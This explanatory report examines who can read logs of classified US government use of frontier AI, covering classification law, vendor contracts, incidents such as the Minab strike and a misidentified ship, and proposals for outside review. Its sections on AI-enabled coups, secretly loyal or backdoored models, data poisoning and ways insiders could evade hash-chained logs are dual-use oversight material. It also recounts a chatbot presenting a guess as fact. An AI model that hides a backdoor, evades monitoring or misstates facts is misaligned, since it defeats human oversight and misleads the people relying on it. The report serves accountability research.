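# Oversight bodies entitled to see logs of classified government use of frontier AI

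## Classified government use of frontier AI and the case for outside review

Intelligence agencies and armed forces now run frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models available at a given time, on secret networks. Many are versions of well-known products such as ChatGPT, Claude and Grok. Usage logs can record who used a model and when, the instructions and data they gave it, its answers, and any actions it took. Few people outside the agency can read these logs. Reporters and the public have no access, courts seldom see classified records, and the company that built the model often can't see the logs either, because its government contract forbids it to keep the data.

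Several bodies could read the logs on the public's behalf, including congressional committees, agency inspectors general and a secret surveillance court. In the United States, the main case here, what each may see depends on secrecy rules and the law under which an agency acts.

### Classification, clearance and compartments

Under Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in 2009, US officials mark information Confidential if its disclosure could damage national security, Secret if the damage could be serious, and Top Secret if it could be exceptionally grave. The military and the intelligence agencies keep separate networks for the upper two levels, and an AI model must run on one of these networks before anyone may give it Secret or Top Secret information.

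A security clearance is an official finding that a person is fit to handle information up to a given level. To see a particular file, the holder must also have a "need to know", and the executive branch decides who has one. Some secrets are further restricted by compartments, which limit access to named people. An official with a Top Secret clearance who is not on a compartment's list may not see what is in it. Intelligence agencies use compartments to protect their sources and methods, and the military uses them for its most sensitive weapons and operations.

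A log takes on the classification of the model's inputs and outputs. If an analyst pastes an intercepted message into a chatbot, the log is as secret as the intercept. When the model combines material from two compartments, only people with access to both may read the log. A reviewer who wanted to search all of an agency's logs would therefore need access to nearly all of its compartments.

### Title 10 and Title 50

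Federal security statutes fall mainly under two titles of the United States Code. Title 10 governs the armed forces, and the armed services committees of Congress oversee what the military does under it. Title 50 contains most intelligence law, including the National Security Act of 1947. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence and the House Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence oversee activities under that law. Title 50 also regulates covert action, in which the government tries to influence events abroad while hiding its role. The president must approve each covert action in a written finding and report it to the intelligence committees. The statute exempts "traditional military activities" but does not define the phrase.

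The boundary is blurred in practice. The National Security Agency (NSA) and the Defense Intelligence Agency belong to both the Defense Department and the intelligence community, and the same troops can act under either title. Navy commandos carried out the 2011 raid that killed Osama bin Laden, but CIA director Leon Panetta was formally in charge and described it as a Title 50 operation. A model could do the same targeting work for a military headquarters and an intelligence agency, and different committees would have jurisdiction over the two sets of logs.

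### Who uses which models

Fortune (2024) reported that Microsoft announced in May 2024 that it was offering OpenAI's GPT-4 for top-secret networks, though the product still needed accreditation. By early 2026 the Defense Department had come to depend on Anthropic's Claude, but it has since been moving to other vendors. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, quoted Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, as saying on September 10 that about 90 percent of the classified work had moved and the rest would follow by the end of the month. Michael also said that users of Maven, a Palantir platform that supports intelligence work and targeting, now had newer versions of ChatGPT and xAI's Grok. xAI had agreed in February to supply Grok for classified systems without conditions, according to a letter to Congress from the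 advocacy group Common Cause (2026) and two allies.

For a time, the NSA took a different approach from its parent department. FedScoop's *Anthropic faces different government responses as Pentagon battle continues* (2026) noted press reports from April and June 2026 that the agency was using Mythos, another Anthropic model. The NSA intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks, so cyber work is a plausible purpose. However, much less is public about cyber operations than about analysis and targeting.

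Officials are pushing AI into target selection, logistics, budgeting and the analysis of raw intelligence, according to a CNN investigation summarised in The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information*. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth released a strategy to give three million military and civilian staff access to leading models "at all classification levels". The strategy also covers AI support for planning, at every stage from campaign design to "kill chain execution", the steps from finding a target to hitting it. Military Times, citing The Washington Post, reported that targeting software produced hundreds of strike coordinates and US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, which began on February 28.

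Staff also use commercial models on GenAI.mil, a separate and unclassified Pentagon platform. One official complained to Vincent that users could not build agents (programs in which a model carries out tasks by itself) there. Accounts of how staff use the platform are a poor guide to use on the secret networks, where suppliers and methods differ.

### The dispute over "any lawful use"

The Pentagon dropped Claude because of a dispute over contract terms. Anthropic had loosened its rules for national security customers but still prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 Hegseth directed that AI contracts permit "any lawful use", and on February 24 he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which summarises the later court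 opinion. Anthropic refused, with a $200 million contract at stake. The department held that vendors must not restrict lawful uses of defense software. Common Cause argued that Anthropic was only asking the Pentagon to honor limits already imposed by the Constitution and the department's own directive on autonomous weapons. On March 3 Hegseth declared Claude a supply chain risk, and three days later the department ordered its removal within 180 days. Anthropic sued in two courts because the government had relied on two statutes. In California, Judge Rita Lin struck down one designation on August 27. She found that officials had wanted to make a public example of the company, and cited the government's own use of Mythos as a sign that its security concerns were insincere. On September 25 the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority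 accepted that Claude's built-in restrictions and the unresolved dispute could make it unreliable in military operations, ABC News reported in *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026), while Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, argued that a contractor openly enforcing its terms is not the kind of risk the law covers. Anthropic asked for a rehearing on October 13. On November 20, Morse wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) that the full court would probably grant one.

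Both sides said they wanted lawful use, but neither the contract language nor the litigation settles who checks whether a given use was lawful. Three episodes from the same year show how hard it is for outsiders to check.

### The Maduro raid

In January 2026 US forces seized Nicolás Maduro, the president of Venezuela, and took him to the United States. News organisations later reported that the military had used Claude in the operation. There is no public record of the prompts or the model's outputs, so the military could have used it for anything from summarising documents to planning the assault.

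A second allegation is that President Donald Trump "spent hours" talking to Grok during an Oval Office meeting with Elon Musk in December 2025, and asked it how Venezuelans would respond to Maduro's capture. The claim comes from press reports that two House Democrats, Jamie Raskin and Robert Garcia, cited in an October letter, which FedScoop's *Trump's AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo* (2026) described. Even if the reports are right, asking about public reaction is not the same as deciding to launch a raid, and only the full exchange would show how much weight the answers carried.

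### The school in Minab

On February 28, the first day of the war, two Tomahawk missiles struck a primary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab. Counts of the dead vary. A United Nations mission reported 157 deaths and found grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. Raskin and Garcia put the number of children killed at 123. Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads US forces in the region, has said that they used "a variety of advanced AI tools" to help pick targets and that humans approved the strike, according to Particle.news' *Pentagon Probes AI Role After U.S. Strike On Iranian School*. The military has therefore confirmed that it used AI in the wider campaign. The Wall Street Journal reported in *U.S. Strikes in Middle East Use Anthropic, Hours After Trump Ban* (2026) that Anthropic's tools were among those in use that day, within hours of Trump's announcement that the government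 would stop using them.

AI's role in the choice of this building is disputed. Sources briefed on preliminary findings told CNN that commanders had created the coordinates from old Defense Intelligence Agency data that did not show a school there. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) relied on former military officials and people familiar with the bombing campaign. According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, the Los Angeles Times reported that investigators had found two central failures: an analyst's note that others missed and computer systems that did not exchange information.

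Bloomberg later reported a larger role for AI. It said that Maven had recommended the site as a target and that officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review had listed overreliance on AI among the causes of the strike, along with outdated imagery and staffing cuts. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) relayed the first claim, and Erfan's *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (2026) relayed the second. David Petraeus, a retired general, said in October that AI had helped with the targeting but that a human had probably made the final decision.

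These versions are less contradictory than the headlines suggest. Software can recommend a school because its data are out of date, and an officer in a hurry can approve the recommendation. Maven also includes more than a language model, so its recommendation may not have come from Claude. Complete logs could settle most of this by showing which component proposed the site, what data it used, and how long the approving officer spent on it. The Pentagon began an investigation in March. Lawmakers demanded the findings in July, as Stewart and Ali (2026) reported in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, but the Pentagon still had not published them as of October 23.

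### The misidentified ship

CNN made the third case public. Lillis and Cohen (2026), in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, wrote that an intelligence report had circulated across the military in the spring, during the war, saying that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons program. Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, summarizes the events as CNN's sources described them. An analyst at Special Operations Command queried a chatbot using intelligence about the ship's manifest. The system combined public information with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the result into a standard intelligence report, and the familiar format made it look like ordinary, checked work. Armed personnel were preparing to board and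 aircraft were already in the air when officials looked more closely at the intelligence and stopped the operation.

This account rests on four anonymous sources. The Pentagon did not respond to CNN's questions, and CNN could not learn what the ship was carrying. If the account is accurate, AI's role is clearer here than in either of the other cases, because the error began with a chatbot's answer. Nothing in the report's format indicated its origin, but a log of the analyst's two sessions would have shown the question, the material the model used and the point at which a guess was first presented as a finding.

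Raskin and Garcia cited both the school and the ship in their October letter. They asked the White House for a closed-door briefing by November 11 on how it retains the inputs and outputs of AI systems and who can see the data. As ranking members, the senior members of their committees' minority party, they could not compel a briefing on their own.

### The argument for outside review

Forethought, a research organisation that studies the consequences of very capable AI, bases its case for outside review on the observation that rulers need people to carry out their orders, and those people can refuse, delay or tell outsiders. Several South Korean commanders refused orders during the constitutional crisis of 2024, which Forethought thinks probably prevented something worse. A government that hands the work of soldiers, analysts and officials to AI systems loses that check, along with the ordinary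 friction of a large bureaucracy.

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) identifies three ways advanced AI could help a small group, or one person, seize power even in an established democracy. Leaders could replace staff with AI systems loyal to them alone. Someone could build AI systems that pass their tests but later act on a secret loyalty. Or a few people could gain exclusive access to unmatched capabilities in weapons design, strategy or hacking.

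Logs would help more with some of these dangers than with others. If an obedient system carries out an unlawful order, the log will contain the order. A record of who used which model would also reveal exclusive access, which is a current concern because a recent executive order gives parts of the government up to 30 days with new models before other trusted partners get them. But logs might show nothing unusual about a secretly loyal system until it acted.

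When an agency misuses an unclassified system, a victim may sue or a reporter may request documents. People harmed by a classified program usually don't know it, so they have nothing to bring to a court. Reporters depend on insiders willing to risk prosecution, and there are fewer insiders when software does the work. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI*, a set of proposals from 2026, adds that AI companies are badly placed to police government customers and that legislatures often lack both access and capacity. The logs may therefore be the only evidence of misuse. They could be good evidence, because AI systems create records automatically and often write out their reasoning. In Forethought's view, this makes AI systems much easier to audit than people, at least in principle.

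Part of the argument is still a forecast. Forethought wrote in 2025 that its coup scenarios require AI far beyond the systems of that time, and people were involved at every important point in the 2026 incidents. An analyst wrote up the ship's cargo, officers stopped the boarding, and four insiders told CNN. A narrower part of the argument already holds. More than seven months after the Minab strike, the public still did not know what the software had done, even though many human witnesses were alive and an official inquiry was under way.

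Whoever can order an abuse may also be able to order the deletion of its record. Forethought concedes that a powerful leader could remove many safeguards on the way to seizing power, but it expects that no one person could remove certain others, including government oversight. On this reasoning, a log protects the public only if someone outside the chain of command can read it and, preferably, holds a copy.

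### Forethought's proposals

The 2026 proposals would start by requiring comprehensive logs of government AI use and making those logs federal records, which an agency may not destroy without the approval of the National Archives. FedScoop reported in its article on the October letter that, under current guidance, agencies should keep AI inputs and results that they rely on in decisions or official business, but each agency decides for itself which uses qualify.

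Storing logs would not by itself reveal problems, so Forethought also proposes software that automatically flags suspicious AI behavior and alerts an oversight body. It suggests congressional committees or something like the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court (FISA court), which approves and supervises certain US surveillance in secret. As worded, the proposal focuses on the AI's behavior. To catch an official misusing an AI that isn't itself behaving suspiciously, the software would also have to examine the official's instructions.

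Whistleblower reform would also strengthen the people involved, in particular by letting national security staff speak more freely to Congress. So would giving the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, more capacity to examine AI in national security work. Forethought thinks all this is achievable because Congress has to pass defense and intelligence bills every year, and because scandals create opportunities for reform. For example, the law that created the FISA court followed the Church Committee, a Senate investigation of intelligence abuses in the 1970s.

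The February letter from Common Cause and its allies made a more modest request, for a recurring report to Congress on the AI capabilities in classified systems, the policies that govern them and the means of ensuring compliance. The committees would learn the rules from such a report but would not see the exchanges in which someone followed or broke them.

### The case for relying on internal controls

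The opposing view is that the Pentagon already controls its own AI and that more reviewers would slow it down. The department's responsible AI principles require military systems to be traceable, reliable and governable, and make personnel responsible for exercising appropriate judgment. Officials told CNN that AI helps commanders decide faster which targets to strike and which forces to move, and that the United States must not fall behind China or another adversary. Hegseth promised to "eliminate bureaucratic barriers" when he presented the January strategy. The ship incident gives this view some support, since people inside the system found the error before anyone boarded and no outside body was involved.

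But they found it very late. CNN also reported that different parts of the military and the intelligence agencies use different tools and safety procedures, with no single standard for verifying AI output. Internal rules are also easy to withdraw. Forethought observes that autonomous weapons are subject only to a department directive, which the department could rescind at any time. Internal controls work best against mistakes, and less well when the person giving the orders is misusing the system, because that person's subordinates run the controls.

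The strength of the objection about speed depends on when the review takes place. Requiring approval before a deployment or an operation takes time, possibly when delay would do the most harm. Reading logs afterwards doesn't delay operations, though it requires money and cleared staff, and a second copy of the logs gives foreign spies another target. Forethought accepts, in a footnote, that some of its rules may slow adoption and that this is a real drawback, because "protecting democracy only matters if the democracy survives foreign competition". It therefore favors safeguards that reduce capability only a little, and logging with later review meets that standard better than most of the others on its list.

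## What the logs contain and who keeps them now

How much a reviewer can learn from a log depends on which parts of an exchange the system stores. Suppose an intelligence analyst on a secret network asks a model what a particular ship is carrying. The analyst logs in under a name and a role. The application adds system instructions, which are standing directions from the agency or the vendor on how the model should behave. It then searches classified databases and gives the model the documents it retrieves, along with the analyst's prompt. The model may write out some reasoning before it answers. It may also make tool calls, which are commands to other software, such as running a search or sending a message. The analyst then uses the answer, usually in a different program.

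A full log would have a field for each of these steps, plus the version of the model.

| Field | Abuse it could reveal | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| User identity and role | Use outside a person's job; one official with a model nobody else can reach | A borrowed account; a superior who dictated the request |
| System instructions | A standing order to ignore a legal limit or to favor one official | Behavior that training has put into the model itself |
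| Retrieved documents | Improper searches of Americans' data; reliance on old sources | Anything the user read elsewhere |
| Prompt | An unlawful request in plain words | The purpose behind an innocent-looking request |
| Visible reasoning | A guess that the model later presents as fact; a concern that it notes and then ignores | Influences on the answer that the model did not write down |
| Answer | What the model told the official, including any warning | Whether anyone read it or believed it |
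| Tool calls | Files the model opened, changed or deleted; messages it sent | Effects in systems that keep their own records |
| Model version | Use of a version without the normal safeguards | What changed between versions, and who changed it |
| Later human action | Approval of a strike after a few seconds' review | Discussions in person or by phone |

Intent is the hardest thing to recover from a log. The same prompt asking for everything known about a journalist could come from an officer who suspects the journalist is a foreign spy or from one who wants revenge for a story. This matters because some of the rules depend on the user's purpose. The contract language in OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) bars the Pentagon from "intentionally" using the system for domestic surveillance of Americans. To judge intent, a reviewer would need the case file or a written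 justification like those analysts already enter for some searches of surveillance databases. A careful user can also split a task into harmless-looking pieces, asking about a person's employer one day and their travel the next, which a reviewer could connect only by searching across many sessions.

Logs also omit anything that happens before someone starts typing. If a commander tells an analyst in a corridor what a report should conclude, the log will show only the analyst's leading questions. An official could also do the sensitive part of a job on a second, unlogged model, such as a commercial chatbot on a phone or a downloaded model on a standalone computer, and use the official system for routine work. President Trump's reported conversation with Grok may be an example. If he used Elon Musk's own account, the only full record could be on the servers of Musk's company. A reviewer might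 notice that a finished report has no matching session in the logs, but only if the agency required staff to declare when AI had helped to write a report.

The last field in the table is often missing because it belongs to another system. To link the two systems, a finished report would have to include the identifier of the session that produced it. Without that identifier, a reviewer can't trace a log to what happened next or trace an operation back to its log.

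### Logs of changes to the model

A much smaller group can change the system itself by retraining the model, replacing it with another version, rewriting its system instructions or turning off the filters that block certain requests. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) describes what a hidden change might do. A model with a backdoor behaves normally until it meets a trigger, such as a particular phrase, and then produces insecure code or other harmful output. A secretly loyal model, which Forethought also warned about, would need no trigger. Banerjee and Aarne judged that models could not yet scheme on someone's behalf in this way but might soon be able to.

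Backdoors are already feasible. Banerjee and Aarne cite an experiment in which Anthropic researchers planted them with only 250 malicious documents, in models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). Frontier models are far larger, so the result doesn't prove that 250 documents would be enough for them, but the number needed did not rise with model size within the range tested.

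Even after the trigger came up, a backdoored model's usage log would show only a bad answer with no explanation. A change log would help explain it by recording who started a training run, what data they used, who approved it and which model it produced. Banerjee and Aarne therefore want tamper-proof logging of the infrastructure companies use to develop and run models, and auditable records of where the training data came from. Much of this work happens at the developer before the government receives the model, so an agency's own logs can't cover all of it. A reviewer could read every entry in a change log, whereas a usage log may hold millions of prompts for each time someone retrains or reconfigures the model.

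The Pentagon's contracts contain a possible example. Two documents described in The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) indicate that the department asked OpenAI to minimize how often its model refused military requests. The department and OpenAI both said that these were drafts released by mistake and that the final contract had no such provision. A change log would show whether anyone had reduced the refusals.

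### How chained hashes expose deletion

Someone who misuses a model may try to erase the evidence. Engineers can make this visible with a cryptographic hash, a function that turns a text of any length into a short string of fixed length. Changing one letter of the text gives a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same one. In a hash chain, the hash of each record also covers the hash before it:

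$$h_n = H(h_{n-1} \,\|\, r_n)$$

Here $r_n$ is the $n$th record, $H$ is the hash function, and the double bar joins the two pieces end to end. If someone alters or removes record 500, its hash no longer matches, and neither does any later hash, because each hash is computed from the one before it.

An insider with full control of the log could still alter or delete a record and then recompute all the later hashes so that the chain looks consistent. To expose this, the agency can send its latest hash to an outside body at regular intervals, perhaps every hour. A forged chain won't match the hashes that body already holds. If the agency adds a random value to each record so that nobody can test guesses, the hashes don't disclose the text behind them. In principle, the outside body could therefore check the log without holding any secrets. It could detect that records were missing, but restoring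 them would take a second copy of the log. An insider could also still delete records made since the last hash was sent without being detected.

The chain does not detect events that were never recorded in it. If an administrator turns logging off for an hour, or runs another copy of the model without logging software, the chain remains valid. To find the gap, a reviewer has to compare the log with an independent source, such as login records, network traffic or processor time. For example, a reviewer would want an explanation if the processors ran for eight hours but the log accounted for only six.

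### Agency servers, cloud hosts and developers

In May 2026 the Defense Department signed agreements with seven companies to deploy AI on its classified networks. The broadcaster DW listed them as OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Nvidia, SpaceX and Reflection, a startup that makes open-source models. Who holds the logs depends partly on each company's role. An agency that runs an open-source model on its own servers can keep the only copy, and the developer sees nothing. In a classified cloud, a host such as Microsoft or Amazon owns the machines and its cleared staff maintain them, but the agency normally controls the logs. In some cases the developer also operates part of the system.

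Classified networks are cut off from the public internet, so the error reports and flagged conversations that a commercial chatbot would send its developer don't reach the company's offices. Only employees with clearances can see a classified exchange, and they may not describe it to uncleared colleagues. When Bloomberg asked Dario Amodei whether the military had used Anthropic's tools in the strike on the school in Minab, he said he did not know, according to The Intercept. Hundreds of Google employees urged their chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to refuse classified work, warning that harmful uses could occur without their knowledge, the Miami Herald reported.

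A contract can restrict the developer further. Under a zero-retention clause, the company keeps no copy of the prompt or the answer after processing a request. This gives foreign spies one fewer target, but it also eliminates a copy that a dishonest official could not delete. Software can still check each request as it passes through and block it or raise an alarm, but nobody at the company can later search past requests for patterns.

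OpenAI says it has kept this kind of real-time check. In an account of its classified agreement published on February 28, 2026 and updated two days later, the company said its models run only in the cloud, behind a "safety stack" that it operates itself. The stack includes classifiers, programs that sort requests or answers by whether they seem to break a rule. OpenAI said this would let it "independently verify" that the Pentagon was not using its models to conduct mass domestic surveillance, direct autonomous weapons or make high-stakes automated decisions. Cleared engineers would help the government use the system, and cleared safety researchers would be "in the loop". The agreement excludes the NSA and the Pentagon's other intelligence agencies, which would need a new agreement. OpenAI could end the contract if the government broke its terms.

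The company did not explain who stores the exchanges, for how long, or whom it would tell about a violation. If it tells no one, an alert might reach only a cleared engineer who is forbidden to discuss it.

The contracts don't supply the missing information about the logs. Through a Freedom of Information Act lawsuit, The Intercept obtained more than 400 pages covering the deals that Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI signed in July 2025, each worth up to $200 million, and later amendments to them. Under these deals, the companies may receive briefings on military missions and threats, and in return they advise the department on its AI strategy. An amendment dated February 27, 2026 also allows OpenAI engineers to work inside combatant commands, the headquarters that direct US operations in each region. Some employees may therefore know a good deal about how the military uses the models, even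 if their company keeps no logs.

The same amendment has a section titled "System Oversight", where terms on logging would most likely appear, but the government redacted all of it. The xAI and Google papers released so far contain no such section, but they also do not include those companies' contracts for classified networks, which might have one.

The Pentagon may not have a complete record either. The Brennan Center's *Business of Military AI* questions whether the department has the data it needs to monitor vendors' proprietary systems. An agency could hold every prompt and answer while only the vendor knew which filters had been active or what had changed in the latest version. Guariglia (2026) argued in his June testimony to a House subcommittee, *Statement of Matthew Guariglia, Ph.D*, that this combination of commercial and government secrecy puts AI systems beyond the reach of independent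 auditors and people who might sue.

Later policy has also weakened the vendors' position. In February, OpenAI claimed "full discretion" over its safety stack. In June, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) directed agencies to ensure that no company can prevent the use of, disable, or materially modify an AI system the military depends on without the government's knowledge and approval. A classifier that only records violations seems compatible with the new policy, but one that blocks a request might count as preventing use. The memorandum also tells agency heads to terminate contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, which gives vendors a reason not to risk blocking requests.

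### When a log counts as a federal record

Congress passed the Federal Records Act in 1950 so that agencies would create, preserve and manage records of their work and decisions (House Oversight Democrats, 2026). Information is a federal record if an agency makes or receives it in the course of public business and preserves it, or should preserve it, as evidence of what the agency did or for the value of the information. An agency may destroy a record only under a schedule that the National Archives has approved.

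Under the National Archives' August 2026 *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials*, using an AI platform does not in itself create a federal record. Prompts and answers that an agency saves in its own systems and uses for official business are likely to qualify. Material that a company's platform merely retains may not, because the agency has not necessarily "received" it under the Act's definition of a record.

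Complete logs, which the Archives calls audit trails, have less protection. A log of everything an agency's employees do with a model isn't a federal record just because the agency has kept it. It becomes one if, for example, the security department copies part of it to investigate an employee. Until then, the agency may be free to delete it without anyone's approval. Legal protection may therefore not begin until someone inside the agency suspects a problem. Logs of abuse that nobody inside has examined may have no legal protection, even though an outside reviewer would most want to see them.

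Some AI records are also short-lived. An agency may destroy a "transitory" record, one that it needs for less than 180 days, as soon as it no longer needs it. It may destroy an "intermediary" record once it has created the later record that the first one was used to produce. The report on the misidentified ship would almost certainly be a federal record. But the agency might treat the chatbot sessions behind it as intermediary and delete them when the report was finished, which would destroy the evidence of how the error arose.

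Parts of the guidance favor preservation. Agencies' policies on AI materials must allow "a proper scrutiny by the Congress", and software that an agency creates or significantly modifies is itself a federal record, unlike a standard commercial product. A heavily customized model might therefore be better protected than the log of its use. But the National Archives wrote the guidance mainly with office work in mind. The common uses it lists are research, summaries, first drafts, meeting notes and revisions, with no mention of targeting or autonomous agents. Forethought's proposal to make comprehensive logs federal records by law would remove most of this uncertainty.

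### Executive-branch rules on logging

The Army appears to have the clearest public rule in the Defense Department. In its *Artificial Intelligence Compliance with Records Management, Privacy Protection* (2025), chief information officer Leonel Garciga ordered the owners of AI systems to retain all user interactions, including prompts and AI-generated content, as official records. Owners must also capture revisions and feedback, and the systems' interfaces must allow audits. Garciga warned that people could use AI to get around records, privacy and disclosure rules "on a large scale".

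The order is not absolute, because it also has system owners decide which parts of an exchange count as records. It covers Army organizations, including the Army's intelligence and cyber commands, and makes no exception for secret networks. But it doesn't bind the other services or the joint commands that run military operations. The analyst in the ship case worked at Special Operations Command, a joint command, so the order probably did not apply.

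Agencies may also keep other records for security reasons. Since 2012 the government's insider-threat standards have required agencies to monitor what users do on classified networks, and that monitoring could capture prompts even where no rule mentions AI. In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum NSPM 12* set cybersecurity requirements for national security systems at least as strict as those for other federal systems. But security staff collect monitoring data to catch leaks and intrusions, and may not look for an authorized user carrying out an improper order.

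The main policy on AI in national security used to be NSM-25, a memorandum that President Biden signed in October 2024. The White House's accompanying *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024) prohibited certain uses and required agencies to assess, test and regularly monitor "high-impact" ones, such as labeling a person a suspected terrorist. Agencies also had to catalogue their high-impact uses and give staff a way to report improper use. A reviewer could use such a catalogue to decide which logs to ask for, but it would not replace them because it lists systems and purposes rather than individual requests.

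The framework barred agencies from circulating intelligence analysis based solely on AI outputs without clearly warning readers that it was. The ship report went out in the spring of 2026, while the framework still applied. If CNN's account is right, and if the analyst added nothing of substance to the chatbot's output, the report broke this rule. A session log would be the best evidence on both points.

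Neither document is still in force. The June memorandum rescinds NSM-25 "and associated guidance". It doesn't name the framework, but that phrase plainly covers it because the framework was issued to carry out NSM-25. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) calls NSM-25 outdated and says it burdened AI adoption with "ideological mandates".

The replacement's public text contains no explicit duty to log. It requires AI systems to be controllable, which it defines as including the ability to monitor their operation and outcomes, and it makes commanders and agency heads accountable for protecting civil liberties. EPIC, a privacy advocacy group, objects in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum Removing Guardrails on AI* that agencies get little guidance on how to do this. Officials were supposed to issue a more detailed governance policy with reporting requirements within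 90 days, as well as a classified annex. The deadline passed around September, but the policy does not appear to be public, so outsiders can't check whether it or the annex requires logging.

### Presidential records and the Raskin and Garcia letter

Records of the president and his closest staff, including the National Security Council, come under the Presidential Records Act of 1978, a different law, which transferred ownership of a president's official records from the president to the public. In their October 2026 letter, Jamie Raskin and Robert Garcia argued that the Act covers both what Trump and his staff type into chatbots and the responses they receive, FedScoop reported. Besides retention policies, they asked about the White House's contracts with AI vendors, its systems for detecting violations, its cybersecurity safeguards and any past incidents of concern.

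Their argument is straightforward if the Act is valid. A president who asks a chatbot how Venezuelans would react to the capture of their leader is doing official business, much as if he had written to an aide with the same question. But on April 1, T. Elliott Gaiser, head of the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, concluded in a 52-page opinion that the Act violates the separation of powers because it lets Congress regulate the presidency without a valid legislative purpose. The White House responded that it would keep its own policy of preserving records, according to The Daily Signal's *Trump White House to Preserve Records Despite DOJ Opinion*. That policy is voluntary, so the president can change it at any time, and Congress and the courts would have no obvious way to enforce it.

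The American Historical Association and several watchdog groups sued and won an order against the administration. According to American Oversight's *Watchdogs, Historians Urge Appeals Court to Uphold Order Blocking Trump's Evasion* (2026), they asked the federal appeals court in Washington in August to uphold it. Raskin and Garcia helped lead a brief on the same side, according to the House Democrats' Litigation Task Force's *House Democrats Litigation Task Force Submits Amicus Brief Defending Watergate Era Law*. The court heard the case on October 16. According to NPR's *Do Americans own the president's papers?* (2026), the government claims that papers created in the White House belong to Trump. Law360's *DC Circ. Questions Trump Records Ownership Claim* reported that the judges pressed the government's lawyer to say where the president's authority over his papers would end.

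A victory for the historians would protect the records but would not make them public soon. The president controls his records while he is in office, and the public must generally wait at least five years after he leaves to request them, or longer if they are classified. If the government wins, Trump could treat his official chatbot exchanges as his own property.

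## What congressional committees are entitled to see

No public statute specifically entitles a congressional committee to read the usage logs of a classified AI system. The executive branch has general duties to tell Congress what it is doing, and committees can demand more information or withhold money if they aren't satisfied. The Congressional Research Service's *Covert Action and Clandestine Activities of the Intelligence Community* (2018) traces these duties to the 1970s, when press reports of intelligence abuses gave Congress reason to oversee intelligence more actively. Some of the resulting arrangements became law, while others remained custom.

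### The duty to inform the intelligence committees

Under section 3091 of Title 50, the president must keep the Senate and House intelligence committees "fully and currently informed" of US intelligence activities, including significant ones that agencies are still planning. The president must also report illegal intelligence activities promptly. An activity can begin without the committees' approval.

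Section 3092 places a similar duty on the director of national intelligence, who coordinates the intelligence agencies, and on the heads of those agencies. They must also give either committee any material in their custody or control that it requests for its work. Section 3093 of the U.S. Code, *Presidential approval and reporting of covert actions*, has a parallel rule for covert action. A usage log on an agency's server is material in the agency's custody, so a committee would have a strong statutory claim to it.

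But the committee has to know enough to ask. These sections don't require an agency to send logs routinely, disclose that it used a model, or let committee staff search its systems. The agency also decides which of its plans are significant and which of its past actions were illegal. Such self-reporting works badly for abuses that the agency has missed or wants to hide, and members of both parties have complained about it. In the Senate Intelligence Committee's report on its annual bill, *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), five Republicans objected that former Director of National Intelligence Avril Haines had not told Congress about any changes in intelligence support to Israel after the October 2023 attacks, although the defense secretary had reported pauses in weapons shipments.

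The request rules also require agencies to comply only as far as is consistent with "due regard" for protecting sources, methods and "other exceptionally sensitive matters". An agency could cite this clause to justify sending a summary instead of a log. However, section 3091, in the U.S. Code (2015), provides that the law gives no authority to withhold information on the ground that telling the committees would be an unauthorized disclosure. Together, the two clauses give an agency some room to decide how it delivers a log and how many people see it, but little support for withholding it from Congress entirely.

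Logs that only a vendor holds are harder to reach, because an agency's duty to share records covers what it has or controls. A broader 1991 provision on missing and captured service members, printed as a note in the U.S. Code, requires agencies to hand over documents held by any "person paid by" them whenever an intelligence committee asks. Similar wording for AI would cover a contractor's records, such as a model's filter settings.

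### Covert action findings and the Gang of Eight

The rules for covert action are stricter. The president's finding must be in writing, though in an emergency it can be written up within 48 hours. It can't approve an action retroactively or authorize anyone to break the law. It must name every agency with a significant part in the action and disclose any outside party that will take part, but contractors don't count as outside parties. A finding therefore doesn't have to name the company that supplied an AI model or disclose that a model was used.

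The president normally reports the finding to both intelligence committees before the action begins. In "extraordinary circumstances affecting vital interests", the president may instead tell only the Gang of Eight, which consists of the party leaders of both chambers and the chairs and ranking members of the two committees. The other members then learn only that a finding exists and its general subject. After 180 days, the president must either open the finding to both committees or give the Gang of Eight written reasons for continuing to restrict it. The statute does not limit how many times the president can renew the restriction. The president must also record which members received a finding and when, but the law does not require an audit trail of the operation itself.

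Significant later changes also require notice. In deciding whether a change is significant, the president must consider factors such as whether it risks loss of life or requires an expansion of existing authorities. None of the listed factors mentions automation. If the CIA replaced human hackers with an AI agent halfway through an operation, the committees would be told only if the president judged the switch significant for some other reason.

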